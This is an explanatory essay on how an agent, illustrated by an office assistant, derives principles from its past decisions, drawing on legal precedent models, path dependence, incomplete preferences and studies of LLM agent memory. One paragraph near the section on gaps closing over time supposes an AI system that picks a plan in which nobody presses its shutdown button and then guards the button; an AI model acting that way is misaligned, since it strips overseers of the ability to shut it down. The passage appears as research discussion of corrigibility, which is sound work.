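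Monday's release of the budget sheet constrains her further. She released it because the request was urgent and came from the project, although nobody had asked the owner, so those two factors together outrank the owner not having been asked. On Tuesday she therefore can't refuse to release the salary file solely because it is confidential, or solely because nobody has asked its owner. She can refuse only by citing both, and she remains free to release it.

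Nine of the sixteen kinds of request have reasons on both sides. Her decisions on Friday and Monday settle three of them. How many more she settles on Tuesday depends on both her decision and the reason she records. If she releases the salary file because the request is urgent, urgency outranks every possible reason against release, and she must grant every later urgent request. That brings the total settled to six. If she releases it because the request is urgent and comes from the project, the total is only four. If she refuses because the file is confidential and nobody has asked its owner, she must refuse every later request where both are true, and the total is six.

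In this model, the ordering of reasons serves as the working principles, and the definitions are the inference rule. The rule assumes that each factor always favours the same side, the assumption that earlier cut 32,768 possible principles to 148. It has one advantage over the Bayesian rule, which is that the assistant adds nothing to the ordering by copying Monday's decision four times on the same facts and for the same reason. This is because an ordering either contains a ranking or does not.

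The model also explains the two conditions on narrowing a rule. *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* proves that two apparently different models of precedent are equivalent. Courts that narrow rules within those conditions are under the same constraints as courts that keep to the established ordering of reasons. Jo ranked Emma's age above her unfinished dinner, so requiring a finished dinner would reverse that ranking. Requiring finished homework would not, because Emma had done hers and Jo never had to weigh unfinished homework against her age.

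### A record that contradicts itself

Suppose the assistant now finds an entry from Thursday that she had forgotten by Friday. Somebody outside the project urgently wanted a confidential document, nobody had asked the owner, and she refused because the document was confidential. Her refusal implies that confidentiality outranks urgency, and Friday's release implies the reverse. No further decision can make this record consistent, so the definition above doesn't permit her to decide any request, even one unrelated to confidentiality.

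Horty suggested a repair, and Canavotto (2022), in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, worked out its consequences. Let $\mathrm{inc}(\Gamma)$ be the set of pairs of reasons that the record ranks both ways. A decision is permitted if and only if

$\mathrm{inc}(\Gamma \cup \{\langle X, R, s \rangle\}) \subseteq \mathrm{inc}(\Gamma)$,

which means that it adds no new inconsistency. For a consistent record, this comes to the same thing as before. For the assistant's record, it gives the following results on Tuesday.

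| Decision on the salary file and stated reason | Record of Friday and Monday | With Thursday added |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse: confidential | Not permitted | Not permitted |
| Refuse: owner not asked | Not permitted | Not permitted |
| Refuse: confidential and owner not asked | Permitted | Permitted |
| Release: urgent | Permitted | Not permitted |
| Release: on the project | Permitted | Permitted |
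| Release: urgent and on the project | Permitted | Permitted |

On Thursday she refused a request on confidentiality alone, but that requester was not on the project. This one is, so Thursday's entry does not allow her to refuse on that ground alone. The entry also stops her from releasing the file on urgency alone. Urgency was her only reason for Friday's release, but she had asked the owner then.

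Canavotto proved that at least one decision is permitted whatever the record contains. The proof uses two kinds of past case. A *defeater* of a proposed decision is a case that was decided the other way for a reason that is also present now, even though the reason now proposed was present then. A *supporter* is a case that was decided the same way for a reason contained in the one now proposed, even though every opposing factor present now was also present then. The record rules out a decision only if it contains a defeater and no supporter.

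Suppose the record rules out releasing a document even for the strongest available reason, which is all the factors for release taken together. Then some past refusal must be a defeater, so the reason for that refusal is present again now, and everything that now favours release was present then. This makes the same refusal a supporter of refusing now on the basis of all the factors for refusal, so she is permitted to refuse. A record can therefore never require her both to release a document and to refuse it.

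Conflicting precedents can still settle a new case. In one of Canavotto's examples, people who have moved abroad ask to pay income tax in their new country. Mr A had a permanent job there but lost because he had spent only a month in the country. Mrs B had a permanent job, a bank account and an equally short stay, and she won because of the job. That ruling conflicts with Mr A's. Mr C has the job and the short stay, but he also still owns a house in his home country. Mrs B did not, so his case is weaker than hers and her win doesn't help him. Mr A lost because of the same short stay, and Mr C has nothing in his favour that Mr A lacked, so Mr C must lose too.

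The check is also practical. A direct search for new inconsistencies would have to examine every pair of opposing reasons, and with twenty factors on each side there are about a trillion pairs. Looking for defeaters and supporters instead takes at most 1,500 comparisons for a record of 500 releases and 500 refusals.

An agent whose past decisions contradict each other needs something like this repaired definition. Friday's contradiction arose because the assistant forgot an entry, and an agent whose memory system misses a fifth of its past, as the best system in Zhang and colleagues' tests did, will probably record more contradictions. The original definition would leave it with no permitted decisions after the first one, while the repaired definition lets it keep making decisions without first working out which of the two entries was the mistake.

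The drawback is that old contradictions remain. If another outsider urgently wants a confidential document whose owner she has asked, Thursday's decision supports refusing and Friday's supports releasing. As long as both decisions stay on record, she may release one such document and refuse the next. Canavotto suggests that when both outcomes are permitted but each contradicts some precedent, one decision is better than another if it has fewer defeaters and at least as many supporters. This works less well for an agent that copies its own past decisions, because five copies of an accidental decision count as five supporters.

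### Rereading an old reason

Under the reason model, the stated reason in each case is fixed, but courts sometimes reinterpret it. The assistant could decide that Friday's release rested on urgency and project membership together. Both factors were present, so the new reading fits the facts. The outsider is not on the project, so Friday's decision would no longer require the assistant to release anything to him.

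Mullins calls this *restrictive reinterpretation*. It replaces the stated reason $R$ with a larger reason $R'$ that was also present in the old case, so that $R \subseteq R' \subseteq X^s$. A court that distinguishes a precedent points to something new in the present case, while a court that reinterprets one points to something in the old case that the present case lacks. For example, under the English doctrine of common employment, an employee injured by a fellow employee could not hold the employer liable. Before the doctrine was abolished, the House of Lords avoided it by rereading earlier precedents as limited to employees engaged in the same activity.

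If courts may do this without limit, they can reinterpret every case as resting on all the factors that favoured its outcome. Mullins proves that the reason model then requires exactly what the result model does, and the reasons that courts gave no longer constrain anyone. According to *Modifying the reason model* (2020), a version of the model in which factors come in degrees, as urgency does, had already turned out to be equivalent to the result model. The paper changes the definitions so that the two models differ.

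One possible solution is to treat the absence of a favourable factor as an unfavourable one. Not being on the project would then count against release, and the assistant would be distinguishing Friday's decision in the ordinary way. Mullins doubts that this always works. In a trade secrets dispute, it helps the plaintiff if the defendant bribed one of the plaintiff's employees, but the absence of a bribe doesn't help the defendant. Missing information is also a problem, because if Friday's entry doesn't record whether the requester was on the project, the assistant can't assume that he wasn't.

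Mullins replies that restrictive reinterpretation is a limited form of overruling. Unlike distinguishing a case, which adds rankings to the ordering, reinterpretation only removes them. It can't change the outcome of the old case or free a court from anything the result model requires. Since it takes away part of what the earlier court decided, there are good reasons to allow it only to courts that also have the power to overrule.

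A stated reason becomes harder to reinterpret with repeated use. In Mullins's example, two courts rule that an airline discriminated by refusing to carry a dog, and both give the reason that the dog was an assistance animal. One dog was on a leash, and the other had its own ticket. To rule against the owner of an assistance dog with neither, a third court would have to reinterpret the first decision as depending on the leash and the second as depending on the ticket. If the second court had expressly applied the first court's reason, these reinterpretations would look opportunistic. Mullins considers a formal requirement to reinterpret related cases together, which would prevent this because the two cases shared no other fact in the passengers' favour. But he is more inclined to treat the restriction as a matter of giving a coherent justification. That concedes a good deal to the critics,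 since a court willing to look unprincipled could still reinterpret each case separately.

### The case for strict rules

The legal scholars Alexander and Sherwin (2012), in *Ordinary Reason Applied to Law*, argue that common-law reasoning has only two plausible models. In the first, a court does whatever is best, all things considered, and gives past decisions whatever weight they naturally have. In the second, rule-based model, the court treats the rules that earlier courts announced as serious rules. *AARM Wrestling* explains that the rules in this model are strict, determine outcomes, and come entirely from individual past cases. In Jack and Jo's house, a strict rule would let Max stay up.

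Alexander and Sherwin (2004), in *Judges as Rulemakers*, defend the second model against compromises in which judges reason from past results or from principles found in the case law. They think analogies and legal principles do not really constrain judges. One could make the same complaint about distinguishing. Any two cases differ somehow, so a court that dislikes a precedent can find a difference and do what it would have done anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that distinguishing also undermines the usual purpose of rules, which is to treat a class of cases alike so that people can predict the outcome.

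The reason model has an answer as long as the list of factors is fixed. Two decisions were enough to settle three of the assistant's nine contested kinds of request, and no clever argument about the facts would reopen them. But on Tuesday she could add to the list by deciding that payroll data is a separate factor, one she didn't have to weigh on Friday or Monday. The encyclopedia proposes a limit on such additions. A court must treat the earlier decision as correct, so it may distinguish a case only if the new fact is a stronger argument against the old outcome than the old facts were. Whether courts can generally make such comparisons is disputed, and Alexander has argued that they can't. His doubt is most serious for an agent that writes its own list of factors, because the agent can add to the list whenever a precedent is inconvenient.

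Alexander and Sherwin name resistance to change as the main drawback of their strict-rule model, and in *The Rule of Rules* they hold that the gap between rules and the morality behind them cannot be closed. Aristotle observed in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that laws have to be stated in general terms even where no general statement is always right. He thought the law should bend in such cases, and he compared a good correction to the lead rulers used on Lesbos, which bent to the shape of the stone. The assistant's first recorded reason was that the request was urgent. Treated as a strict rule, that reason would oblige her to release every urgently needed document until she overruled it.

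The view that precedents set strict rules also fits legal practice poorly. A lower court may distinguish a decision that it has no power to overrule, which would be strange if distinguishing meant amending a superior court's rule. This objection is weaker against Alexander and Sherwin, because their argument is largely about what courts ought to do rather than what they do.

### When one agent is both courts

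The assistant is like a court applying its own precedent, since she made Friday's decision and must make Tuesday's. She can always overrule herself, so by Mullins's test she may also reinterpret her own reasons, and what she wrote on Friday binds her only as far as she lets it. In law, the collapse into the result model threatens mainly the highest courts, but she faces that risk every day.

Repeated use of a reason gives the assistant less protection than it gives courts, because she may only have looked up her own earlier reason. When a second court applies the first court's reason, a new set of judges has considered and accepted it.

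She also has better grounds for rereading than a court does. She may have cared on Friday that the requester was on the project but left it out of a hurried note. A later court has to work from what the judges wrote, but she may remember what she was thinking. On the evidential reading, adding the missing factor corrects the record if her memory is accurate and she isn't looking for an excuse. On the constitutive reading, no fact outside the record could make the addition a correction, so editing the note changes her values.

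The purpose of following precedent also changes when an agent is alone. *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* justifies the practice as a form of social coordination. Courts gradually build a shared ordering of reasons, each responding to the circumstances in front of it. Jack and Jo have a similar purpose, since without their agreement Max could ask whichever parent was more lenient. An agent alone has nobody to coordinate with in this way. The encyclopedia does allow that a person's past decisions can matter when someone has relied on them or come to expect similar ones. For example, the assistant's colleagues may have planned their week expecting urgent requests to go through.

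Judges and such agents differ most in how they make the decisions that precedent leaves open. The decisions from Friday and Monday settle three of the nine contested kinds of request, but not the salary file. A judge would decide such a case on the merits as she sees them, and over time the ordering of reasons combines the values of many judges. An agent in the pure loop has no view of the merits apart from its record, which permits either answer, so its choice has to come from something else, such as an instruction, a disposition from training or a coin toss. The assistant then writes down a reason, and from Wednesday on, that reason outranks the reasons it was weighed against.

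## Path dependence in principles drawn from past choices

If the assistant had received the same requests in a different order, she might now have different principles. *Path dependence* means that later principles depend on the order or accidents of earlier choices. Some of it is harmless, because the effect of an early choice fades. In other cases, an early accident permanently determines how the agent decides.

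### Two requests in two orders

Suppose the assistant starts with an empty record and receives two requests, each from someone who urgently needs a different confidential document. One is from an insider, who works on the project, and the other is from an outsider, who doesn't. Both times the assistant asks the document's owner, who leaves the decision to her. She is inclined to say yes to the insider and no to the outsider, and she likes to keep her notes short.

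If the insider asks first, she releases the document and writes "urgent". In the reason model, urgency now outranks confidentiality. When the outsider asks, confidentiality is the only reason she could give for refusing, so she must release that document too.

If the outsider asks first, she refuses and writes "confidential" as her reason, which puts confidentiality above urgency. When the insider then asks, she can't release the document on urgency alone. She can release it on the grounds that the request is both urgent and from the project, because the outsider's case never weighed those two factors together against confidentiality.

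She had the same inclinations both times, but the next outsider who makes the same kind of request will get the document only under the first history. This is because her note about the insider was broad. A reason that cites fewer factors covers more cases, so citing only "urgent" already committed her to granting the outsider's request. If she had written "urgent and on the project", the note would not have settled the outsider's request, and she would have refused it. Her record would then have held the same two entries as when the outsider asked first.

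The reason model tests a new decision against the set of past cases regardless of their dates, so reordering a finished record changes nothing. Order matters only because each decision has to fit the cases already in the record when the agent makes it.

She could also undo the effect later by rereading her note about the insider more narrowly. In *Revised-Path Dependence*, Bednar, Page and Toole (2017) study such processes, in which a current outcome can change or reinterpret a past one.

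### Effects that fade and effects that last

Writers on path dependence often mean only that history matters. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, distinguishes two ways it can matter. A process is *outcome-dependent* if what happens in one period depends on what happened before. It is *equilibrium-dependent* if the long-run distribution of outcomes depends on what happened before. Equilibrium dependence implies outcome dependence, but not the reverse. In early Stuart England, for example, eligible men took turns in elected office. Who held a seat in a given year depended on who had already held it, yet over time each man held it about equally often.

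According to the ergodic theorem in probability, a process has the same long-run distribution of outcomes wherever it starts if it has a finite number of possible states, the rule for moving between them never changes, and some sequence of moves leads from any state to any other. Anyone who claims that an early choice has lasting effects therefore has to explain why the theorem doesn't apply.

With four factors, the assistant's reasons can be ordered in only finitely many ways. Suppose the mix of requests and her own inclinations stay fixed. If she never overrules or reinterprets a decision, the theorem doesn't apply, because each new case can only add rankings. Once urgency outranks confidentiality, no later decision can undo that. If she overrules now and then, and could eventually get from any ordering to any other by doing so, the theorem does apply and her first note has no permanent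 effect. Even then, the result may have little practical use, since Page warns that a process with a very large number of states can take so long to reach equilibrium that the prediction is meaningless.

Many authors attribute path dependence to *increasing returns*, where an option becomes more rewarding the more often people choose it. Page uses simple examples to prove that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for lasting effects. Constraints that exclude other options can also cause them, and he applies this to legal doctrines, technologies and cities. The assistant's first note creates such a constraint by ruling out an answer she could otherwise have given the outsider, even though citing urgency doesn't become more rewarding with use.

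### Copying at random from the record

Suppose the assistant decides each request that precedent leaves open by picking a past decision at random and copying it. She starts with one release and one refusal on file so that she has something to pick from.

This is Pólya's urn, a standard model in probability. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. At each step someone draws a ball at random, then puts it back with another of the same colour. Pemantle (2007) reports in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* that the share of red balls approaches a limit, and that with this starting point every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. One assistant might end up releasing 80 per cent of the documents and another 15 per cent, after following the same procedure on the same requests. Pemantle remarks that people outside probability theory often need a long explanation before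 they accept that the limit is random, and that researchers in several fields have rediscovered this under names such as "lock-in".

The share has no tendency to drift in either direction. If $r$ of the $n$ decisions on file are releases, the expected share after one more decision is

$\dfrac{r}{n}\cdot\dfrac{r+1}{n+1} + \dfrac{n-r}{n}\cdot\dfrac{r}{n+1} = \dfrac{r}{n}$.

If her first decision is a release, the file holds two releases and one refusal, and the expected long-run share of releases rises from one half to two thirds. The chance that she will release more often than she refuses in the long run rises from 50 to 75 per cent. Her hundredth decision changes the expected share by less than one percentage point.

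The same set of decisions is equally probable in any order. Two releases followed by a refusal have a probability of $\frac12\cdot\frac23\cdot\frac14 = \frac1{12}$, and a refusal followed by two releases has a probability of $\frac12\cdot\frac13\cdot\frac24 = \frac1{12}$. What she does next depends only on how many releases and refusals are on file. Page therefore calls the urn "phat-dependent" rather than path-dependent in the strict sense, using an anagram of "path" for processes in which past events matter but their order doesn't. An early decision still has more influence than a later one, because the file is smaller when it goes in and more of the decisions that might copy it are still to come.

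The mathematics also bears on the evidential and constitutive readings. Suppose a second assistant never consults a record and instead releases with a fixed probability, set once by chance with every value equally likely. The two assistants produce any given sequence of decisions with exactly the same probability, because the urn's draws, given the share it ends up with, behave like independent draws at that rate. Yet only the second assistant has a disposition beyond the record, which her record reveals. Nobody could tell the two apart from their files, however long, and neither could the assistants themselves if the files were all they had. Someone would have to change an early entry and see whether later decisions changed too.

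Small changes to the copying procedure have large effects. If she always follows the majority on file, her first decision breaks the tie and she makes the same decision forever. A less extreme rule is to draw three past decisions, returning each to the file before drawing the next, and follow the majority of the three. Pemantle gives this as an example in which the share of releases always ends at 0 or 1. After one release, two thirds of the file is releases, but the chance that her next decision is a release is already 74 per cent. The rule keeps exaggerating the majority in this way until one answer takes over.

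### Adding an outside standard

No real agent only copies its record. Suppose that in 10 per cent of cases, chosen at random, the assistant decides by a standard that doesn't come from the record, such as an instruction or a supervisor's ruling. Under that standard, she would release a share $q$ of the documents. If the share of releases on file is $x$, she now releases the next document with probability $0.9x + 0.1q$.

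The expected change in the share $x$ is now downward whenever $x$ is above $q$ and upward whenever it is below. A theorem Pemantle proves for processes of this kind implies that $x$ converges to $q$ with probability 1, whatever she did first.

It converges very slowly, though. When $n$ decisions are on file, the next one shrinks the expected deviation from $q$ by a factor of only $1 - 0.1/(n+1)$. After her first decision there are three entries on file, so the fraction of the expected deviation that survives a thousand more decisions is

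$\displaystyle\prod_{k=4}^{1003}\left(1-\frac{0.1}{k}\right) \approx 0.57$.

If the standard would release half the documents, she can expect about 59 per cent of her file to be releases after those thousand decisions if her first decision was a release, and about 41 per cent if it was a refusal. Halving the deviation takes about 3,500 decisions, and reducing it by nine tenths takes about 35 billion. If the standard decides half of all cases instead of a tenth, only about 6 per cent of the deviation remains after the first thousand.

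Convergence in theory can mean even less in practice than this. Pemantle mentions an urn in which each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and one of the other colour. The share of each colour still converges to one half, but halving the expected deviation from one half takes roughly $10^{150}$ times as many draws.

On the evidential reading, this is a problem of slow learning. If the standard is the agent's true values, and these influence one case in ten, the record would be a poor guide to them for any realistic length of time. On the constitutive reading, the agent has no reason to regard the gap between the record and the standard as an error unless it already gives the standard some authority over the record.

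Forgetting makes the first decision's effect fade faster. If she copies only from the last twenty entries and still follows the standard a tenth of the time, less than a thousandth of that effect remains after a thousand more decisions. But if she copies from the last twenty entries and follows no standard, all twenty will eventually agree by chance, and from then on she can never decide differently. An agent with a short memory therefore needs some outside input even more than one that remembers everything.

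### Path dependence in the law

The legal scholar Oona Hathaway gave the standard account of path dependence in common law. She distinguishes three kinds, as *The Virtue of Path Dependence in the Law* (Sourgens, 2016) reports. The first is increasing returns to precedent, since a court that follows an earlier decision saves the work of solving the problem again. The second is an evolutionary pattern, in which long periods of calm end in short bursts of change when technology or society shifts. The third is sequencing, where the order in which issues reach the courts affects where the law ends up.

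Her example of sequencing is the campaign by the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, against *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 decision that allowed racial segregation. The NAACP first won cases about law and graduate schools, which gave the Court rulings to build on in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision that held segregated public schools unconstitutional. The assistant's two requests work the same way, except that she didn't choose which came first.

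Hathaway concludes that early results may become locked in. Page describes the same doctrine, *stare decisis*, more mildly. Early decisions carry weight, but courts can and do overturn them, so the future is biased towards them but not determined by them. In terms of the urn, courts always have some outside input.

Sourgens accepts most of Hathaway's description but still defends path dependence. He argues that more flexibility would tend towards arbitrary rule. He also thinks the law is more open to change than it looks, because courts can distinguish an old case when circumstances have changed. American courts once regarded drivers as negligent if they didn't get out at a railway crossing to look for trains, a rule he says changes in technology made obsolete. Courts also treated phones like any other container that police might search, until smartphones began to hold so much personal information.

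These examples support him where the facts have changed, but not where the first court weighed the reasons badly and the facts have stayed the same, which is the kind of accident that matters most for the assistant. A new kind of document might give her grounds to distinguish her first decision, but the passage of time won't.

In *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, Niblett, Posner and Shleifer tested whether the law settles over time. They followed the economic loss rule, which restricts lawsuits over purely financial harm, through 465 appellate decisions on construction disputes in American state courts between 1970 and 2005. The rule did not settle into a stable form, and it developed differently in different states. Chance differences in early decisions could produce this divergence if their effects lasted, but so could differences between the states' judges and economies. The rule's failure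 to settle counts against the simplest form of lock-in, in which a state's first decisions fix its rule permanently.

When courts overrule more freely, early accidents shape the law less, but the law doesn't necessarily improve. Gennaioli and Shleifer (2007), in *Overruling and the Instability of Law*, model appellate judges who replace rules to suit their own preferences, although each change is somewhat burdensome to them. The rules are unstable and rarely converge to efficient ones, those that would serve society best overall, because a judge who replaces a rule discards what was good about it along with what was biased.

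The same two economists get a more favourable result for distinguishing in *The Evolution of Common Law*. Their judges still have personal agendas, but instead of replacing a rule, they add a relevant fact that the earlier court left out. This makes the law more precise, and the biases of judges with different agendas tend to offset one another. The law therefore improves on average, although it becomes fully efficient only under very special conditions.

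An agent that distinguishes its own precedents gets only half of this benefit. Each new factor can still make its principles more precise, but the same agent makes every distinction, so a bias it brings to all of them does not cancel out. If the assistant tends to notice facts that favour release, each refinement of her rules will lean towards release.

### Whether such an agent can be exploited

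An agent whose choices depend on what it did before might seem easy to exploit. Suppose the assistant's past choices establish that more time on the project is better than less, but not how project work ranks against chasing owners for permissions. She has planned four hours on the project for Thursday afternoon when a colleague asks her to spend the afternoon on permissions instead. She agrees, since she has no preference against it. Another colleague then asks her to drop the permissions and do three hours on the project and an hour of filing, which she considers worthless. She agrees for the same reason, and ends up with three hours on the project instead of the four she had planned.

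Decision theorists call such a sequence a *money pump*, because someone could charge the victim at each step. It depends on a *preferential gap*, which differs from indifference. If she were indifferent between four hours on the project and an afternoon on permissions, ten extra minutes on the project would make her prefer it. With a gap, she may still have no preference after a small improvement to one option. Preferences with such gaps are called *incomplete*.

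In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses such pumps to argue that rationality requires complete preferences. Wentworth and Lorell reach a related conclusion in *Why Not Subagents?* Wentworth also withdraws his earlier view there that an agent with incomplete preferences need not follow a *dominated* strategy, one that leaves it worse off than another available strategy would.

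The philosopher Elliott Thornley disagrees, pointing out in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that nothing in the agent's preferences forces it through the pump. The assistant could have refused the second swap. She only needs a rule never to choose an option she considers worse than one she has already turned down. She turned down four hours on the project, so she won't now accept three.

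Thornley proves that the rule never makes an agent act against its own preferences if the agent's strict preferences are transitive (if it prefers $X$ to $Y$ and $Y$ to $Z$, it prefers $X$ to $Z$), it knows in advance which offers are coming, and it can work backwards from what it would choose later to what it should choose now. Suppose the rule did force a bad choice. The agent has turned down $X$ and must now choose between $Y$ and $Z$. It prefers $X$ to $Y$, so the rule requires it to take $Z$, even though it prefers $Y$ to $Z$. By transitivity, it also prefers $X$ to $Z$. The agent would therefore have foreseen that it preferred $X$ to both later options, and wouldn't have turned $X$ down.

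The rule makes her choices depend on history in a harmless way. On a fresh afternoon, she may choose either permissions or three hours on the project, but if she has already turned down four hours, she may choose only permissions. To follow the rule, she needs a record of the options she rejected as well as those she took, and many records leave out the rejected ones.

Transitivity is a more serious difficulty, because the reason model doesn't guarantee it. Starting from an empty record, the assistant could decide four requests, each with one factor for release and one against, so that urgency outranks confidentiality, not having asked the owner outranks urgency, project membership outranks not having asked the owner, and confidentiality outranks project membership. The model permits all four decisions because no two of these rankings contradict each other. But together the rankings form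 a cycle, which no fixed set of weights for the factors could produce. Nobody can use this cycle directly to money-pump her, since she can't trade reasons for and against a release. But if she ranked outcomes in the same piecemeal way, Thornley's proof wouldn't apply to her.

The rule also covers only past choices. Suppose switching to permissions would let her switch again, to five hours on the project. She could keep her original four hours and miss a certain improvement without breaking the rule, because she has turned nothing down yet. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proposes a stronger rule, dynamic strong maximality. The agent looks ahead and excludes any plan worse than another available plan. If several plans remain, it may pick any that was not worse than an available plan at an earlier point. Petersen proves that an agent that follows this rule never accepts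 a sure loss or misses a sure gain, even in many cases where it is uncertain what will happen.

### Whether the gaps close over time

A rule that forbids more and more options as the agent turns things down might eventually leave the agent no freedom. It would then behave like an agent with complete preferences, and its apparent preferences would depend on its early choices. Petersen calls this *trammelling* and concludes that whether it happens depends on the situation.

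Petersen argues that no trammelling occurs if the agent knows all the choices it may face. The agent picks a whole plan at the start, when many plans are permissible. A hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water may set off towards either. If it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay all along. Petersen acknowledges that this part of the case is a conceptual argument, not a theorem.

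The theorems concern an agent that faces choices it had never considered. If those choices involve only options it already knew about, it remains as free to choose as before. If they include new options, it can lose some freedom. For example, the assistant might give up four hours for permissions and then unexpectedly be offered three hours on the project. She would have to refuse, although she has no preference between three hours and permissions, and an onlooker would think she preferred permissions.

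Petersen proves a limit on this effect when the options fall into classes such that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. However many surprises it meets, the agent can still choose freely among at least as many options as there are classes, because the best option in each class is never worse than anything the agent has given up. If the two classes are project work and permissions, at least two options always remain open.

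The limit holds only if options divide into classes such that the agent can't compare any option in one class with any option in another, which is unusual. Most people who can't rank four hours of one task against four hours of another would still prefer a whole week of the first to five minutes of the second, so they can compare some options across classes. A weaker result still holds in such cases. The agent remains free to choose among options it can't compare with each other, provided that no option it has known is better than any of them.

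One reader of Petersen's post objected that the argument about plans only moves the trammelling to the start, because the agent picks a plan arbitrarily and from then on behaves as if its preferences were complete. This matters because the work was prompted by Thornley's proposal to build AI systems with preferential gaps so that they will let people shut them down. A system might be permitted at the outset to follow either a plan in which someone presses the shutdown button or one in which nobody does. If it picks the second and then guards the button, the fact that it could have picked the first doesn't help anyone shut it down. Petersen replies that the options permitted at the outset show where the agent has no strict preference. This doesn't address the objection, which was about the agent's behaviour.

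The gaps close for a different reason when an agent infers its principles from its record. Petersen's agent keeps its preferences throughout, and its past only limits which options it may take. The assistant, however, treats her past choices as evidence of what she prefers. If she refuses three hours on the project only because of the rule, and then writes down "permissions over project work", she turns a restriction on one afternoon into one of her principles.

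The reason model closes gaps quickly. Friday's and Monday's decisions left only six kinds of request open. A decision on any of these settles that kind unless she later overrules or reinterprets the decision, so after at most six more such decisions she will have a fixed answer to every request she can describe with her four factors. Some of those answers may have started as arbitrary choices. To keep a gap open after an arbitrary choice, she would have to record that the choice was arbitrary, and her inference rule would have to ignore that choice.

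## Language-model agents that reuse their stored experience

An agent that treats its past choices as preferences can turn a random choice into a principle. Most language-model agents with a memory use their past more crudely, by imitating old runs that resemble the current task. Since 2025, several research groups have run such agents through long series of tasks to find out how their memories change them.

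### Storing, retrieving and acting

Suppose the office assistant is a program of this kind. Its memory holds $N$ past requests, each paired with a trajectory that shows how the agent handled it: $(q_1, e_1), \dots, (q_N, e_N)$. When a new request $q$ arrives, the program goes through five steps:

1. It converts $q$ into an *embedding*, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
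2. It compares this list with those of the stored requests and picks the $K$ closest.
3. It copies those $K$ requests and their trajectories into the context window as worked examples.
4. The model reads the examples and the new request, and produces a new trajectory $e$.
5. The program decides whether to add $(q, e)$ to the memory, and sometimes deletes older pairs.

The closest match to Tuesday's request for the salary file is probably Monday's request for the budget sheet, because the same person urgently wanted a similar document both times. A court would ask whether confidentiality justifies treating the two cases differently, but the search measures only how similar the requests are overall. The model has to identify the difference itself, and the example it was given shows a document being released.

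*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three agents that work this way. One wrote code to answer 2,392 questions about electronic health records. Another planned a car's path over the next three seconds in 2,000 traffic situations, and a third identified the type of network attack in 1,200 samples of internet traffic. Most of the experiments used a small model, GPT-4o-mini. The agents started with 100 to 180 stored examples and retrieved between one and four for each task.

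The researchers found a pattern they call *experience-following*. When a new task closely resembled a retrieved one, the agent's output usually resembled the retrieved output. For the health-records agent, they measured the similarity between outputs with software that detects plagiarism in code. This correlation is weak evidence of copying, since similar tasks often have similar right answers. The researchers also plotted running averages of the two similarities, which could rise together just because the memory was filling up.

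Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Xiong and colleagues compared the driving agent with a version that retrieved the same examples, but with the correct path in place of each stored one. The ordinary agent did worse from the start. When it stored every run, the gap widened as it completed more tasks, because flawed paths served as examples for later paths, which were then stored too. The researchers call this *error propagation*.

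How much damage errors did depended on which runs the agent stored. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

| Runs added to memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| All | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Those a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Those that agreed with the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

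Two of the agents did worse when they stored every new example than when they stored none, and the third did about the same either way. The health-records agent used a weak filter, storing examples only if the model had signalled that it was finished, but this more than doubled its accuracy compared with storing everything. The driving agent, however, did better with no new examples than with those a language model had approved.

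The researchers also tried deleting records that had repeatedly served as examples for poor runs. When they judged the runs against known answers, deletion raised accuracy from 38.9 to 42.7 per cent on health records and from 63.3 to 67.7 per cent on network attacks. When they also deleted records that the agent had rarely retrieved recently, the health-records agent did just as well with 248 records instead of 1,012. When a language model judged the runs, deletion reduced accuracy on network attacks from 60.7 to 53.1 per cent, apparently because the model's judgments led to the deletion of good examples.

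Many of the deleted records looked relevant but were poor guides to the task. Luo and colleagues describe a related problem with outdated knowledge. It can still match a new task closely in meaning, so similarity search can't detect that it is no longer true.

The best results all depended on using known answers, in place of a careful human reviewer, to decide what to keep. In the terms used for Pólya's urn, these decisions were all based on an outside standard. An assistant whose decisions nobody checks has to store everything or rely on its own judgment of what to keep.

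### Keeping records or keeping rules

Many agents also store rules inferred from their trajectories. Such a rule can be wrong, and deleting it may not get rid of the mistake.

Suppose the assistant infers from Monday's release that it should give project members whatever they urgently need, and stores that as a rule. It follows the rule on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, releasing a confidential file each day. On Friday a supervisor deletes the rule. The next time the assistant reviews its trajectories for lessons, it finds that it granted four urgent requests from project members, and infers the same rule again.

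Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this *error reproduction* in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. It is another case of counting one choice several times, because three of the four releases happened only because of the rule they now seem to support. To prevent it, the supervisor would have to delete those three releases as well, or mark them as products of the deleted rule.

Wang and colleagues break the process into three probabilities. Consider one occasion on which the agent infers a new rule. Let $q$ be the probability that it reads at least one record made while a bad rule was in its context window. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the new rule is also bad, given that it has read such a record, and let $\eta$ be the probability that the agent then stores the new rule. The probability that all three things happen is

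$q\,\alpha\,\eta$.

If $q = 0.5$, $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\eta = 0.9$, a bad rule leads to another stored bad rule 18 per cent of the time. Screening new rules lowers $\eta$, and refusing to learn from contaminated records makes $q$ zero. The formula covers only one occasion and doesn't imply that errors multiply over time.

The researchers' own remedy, which they call *anti-persistence*, keeps trajectories and their outcomes but never stores a rule. For each new task, the program retrieves some trajectories and chooses how to use them based on what has worked on similar tasks. It can show them to the model unchanged, or have a language model turn successful runs into a pattern of actions or a general plan, or turn failed runs into warnings. It discards this guidance when the task is over. This is close to the pure loop, in which the agent computes $P_t = I(R_t)$ afresh before each decision,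 whereas an agent that stores its rules also bases its new principles on its old ones.

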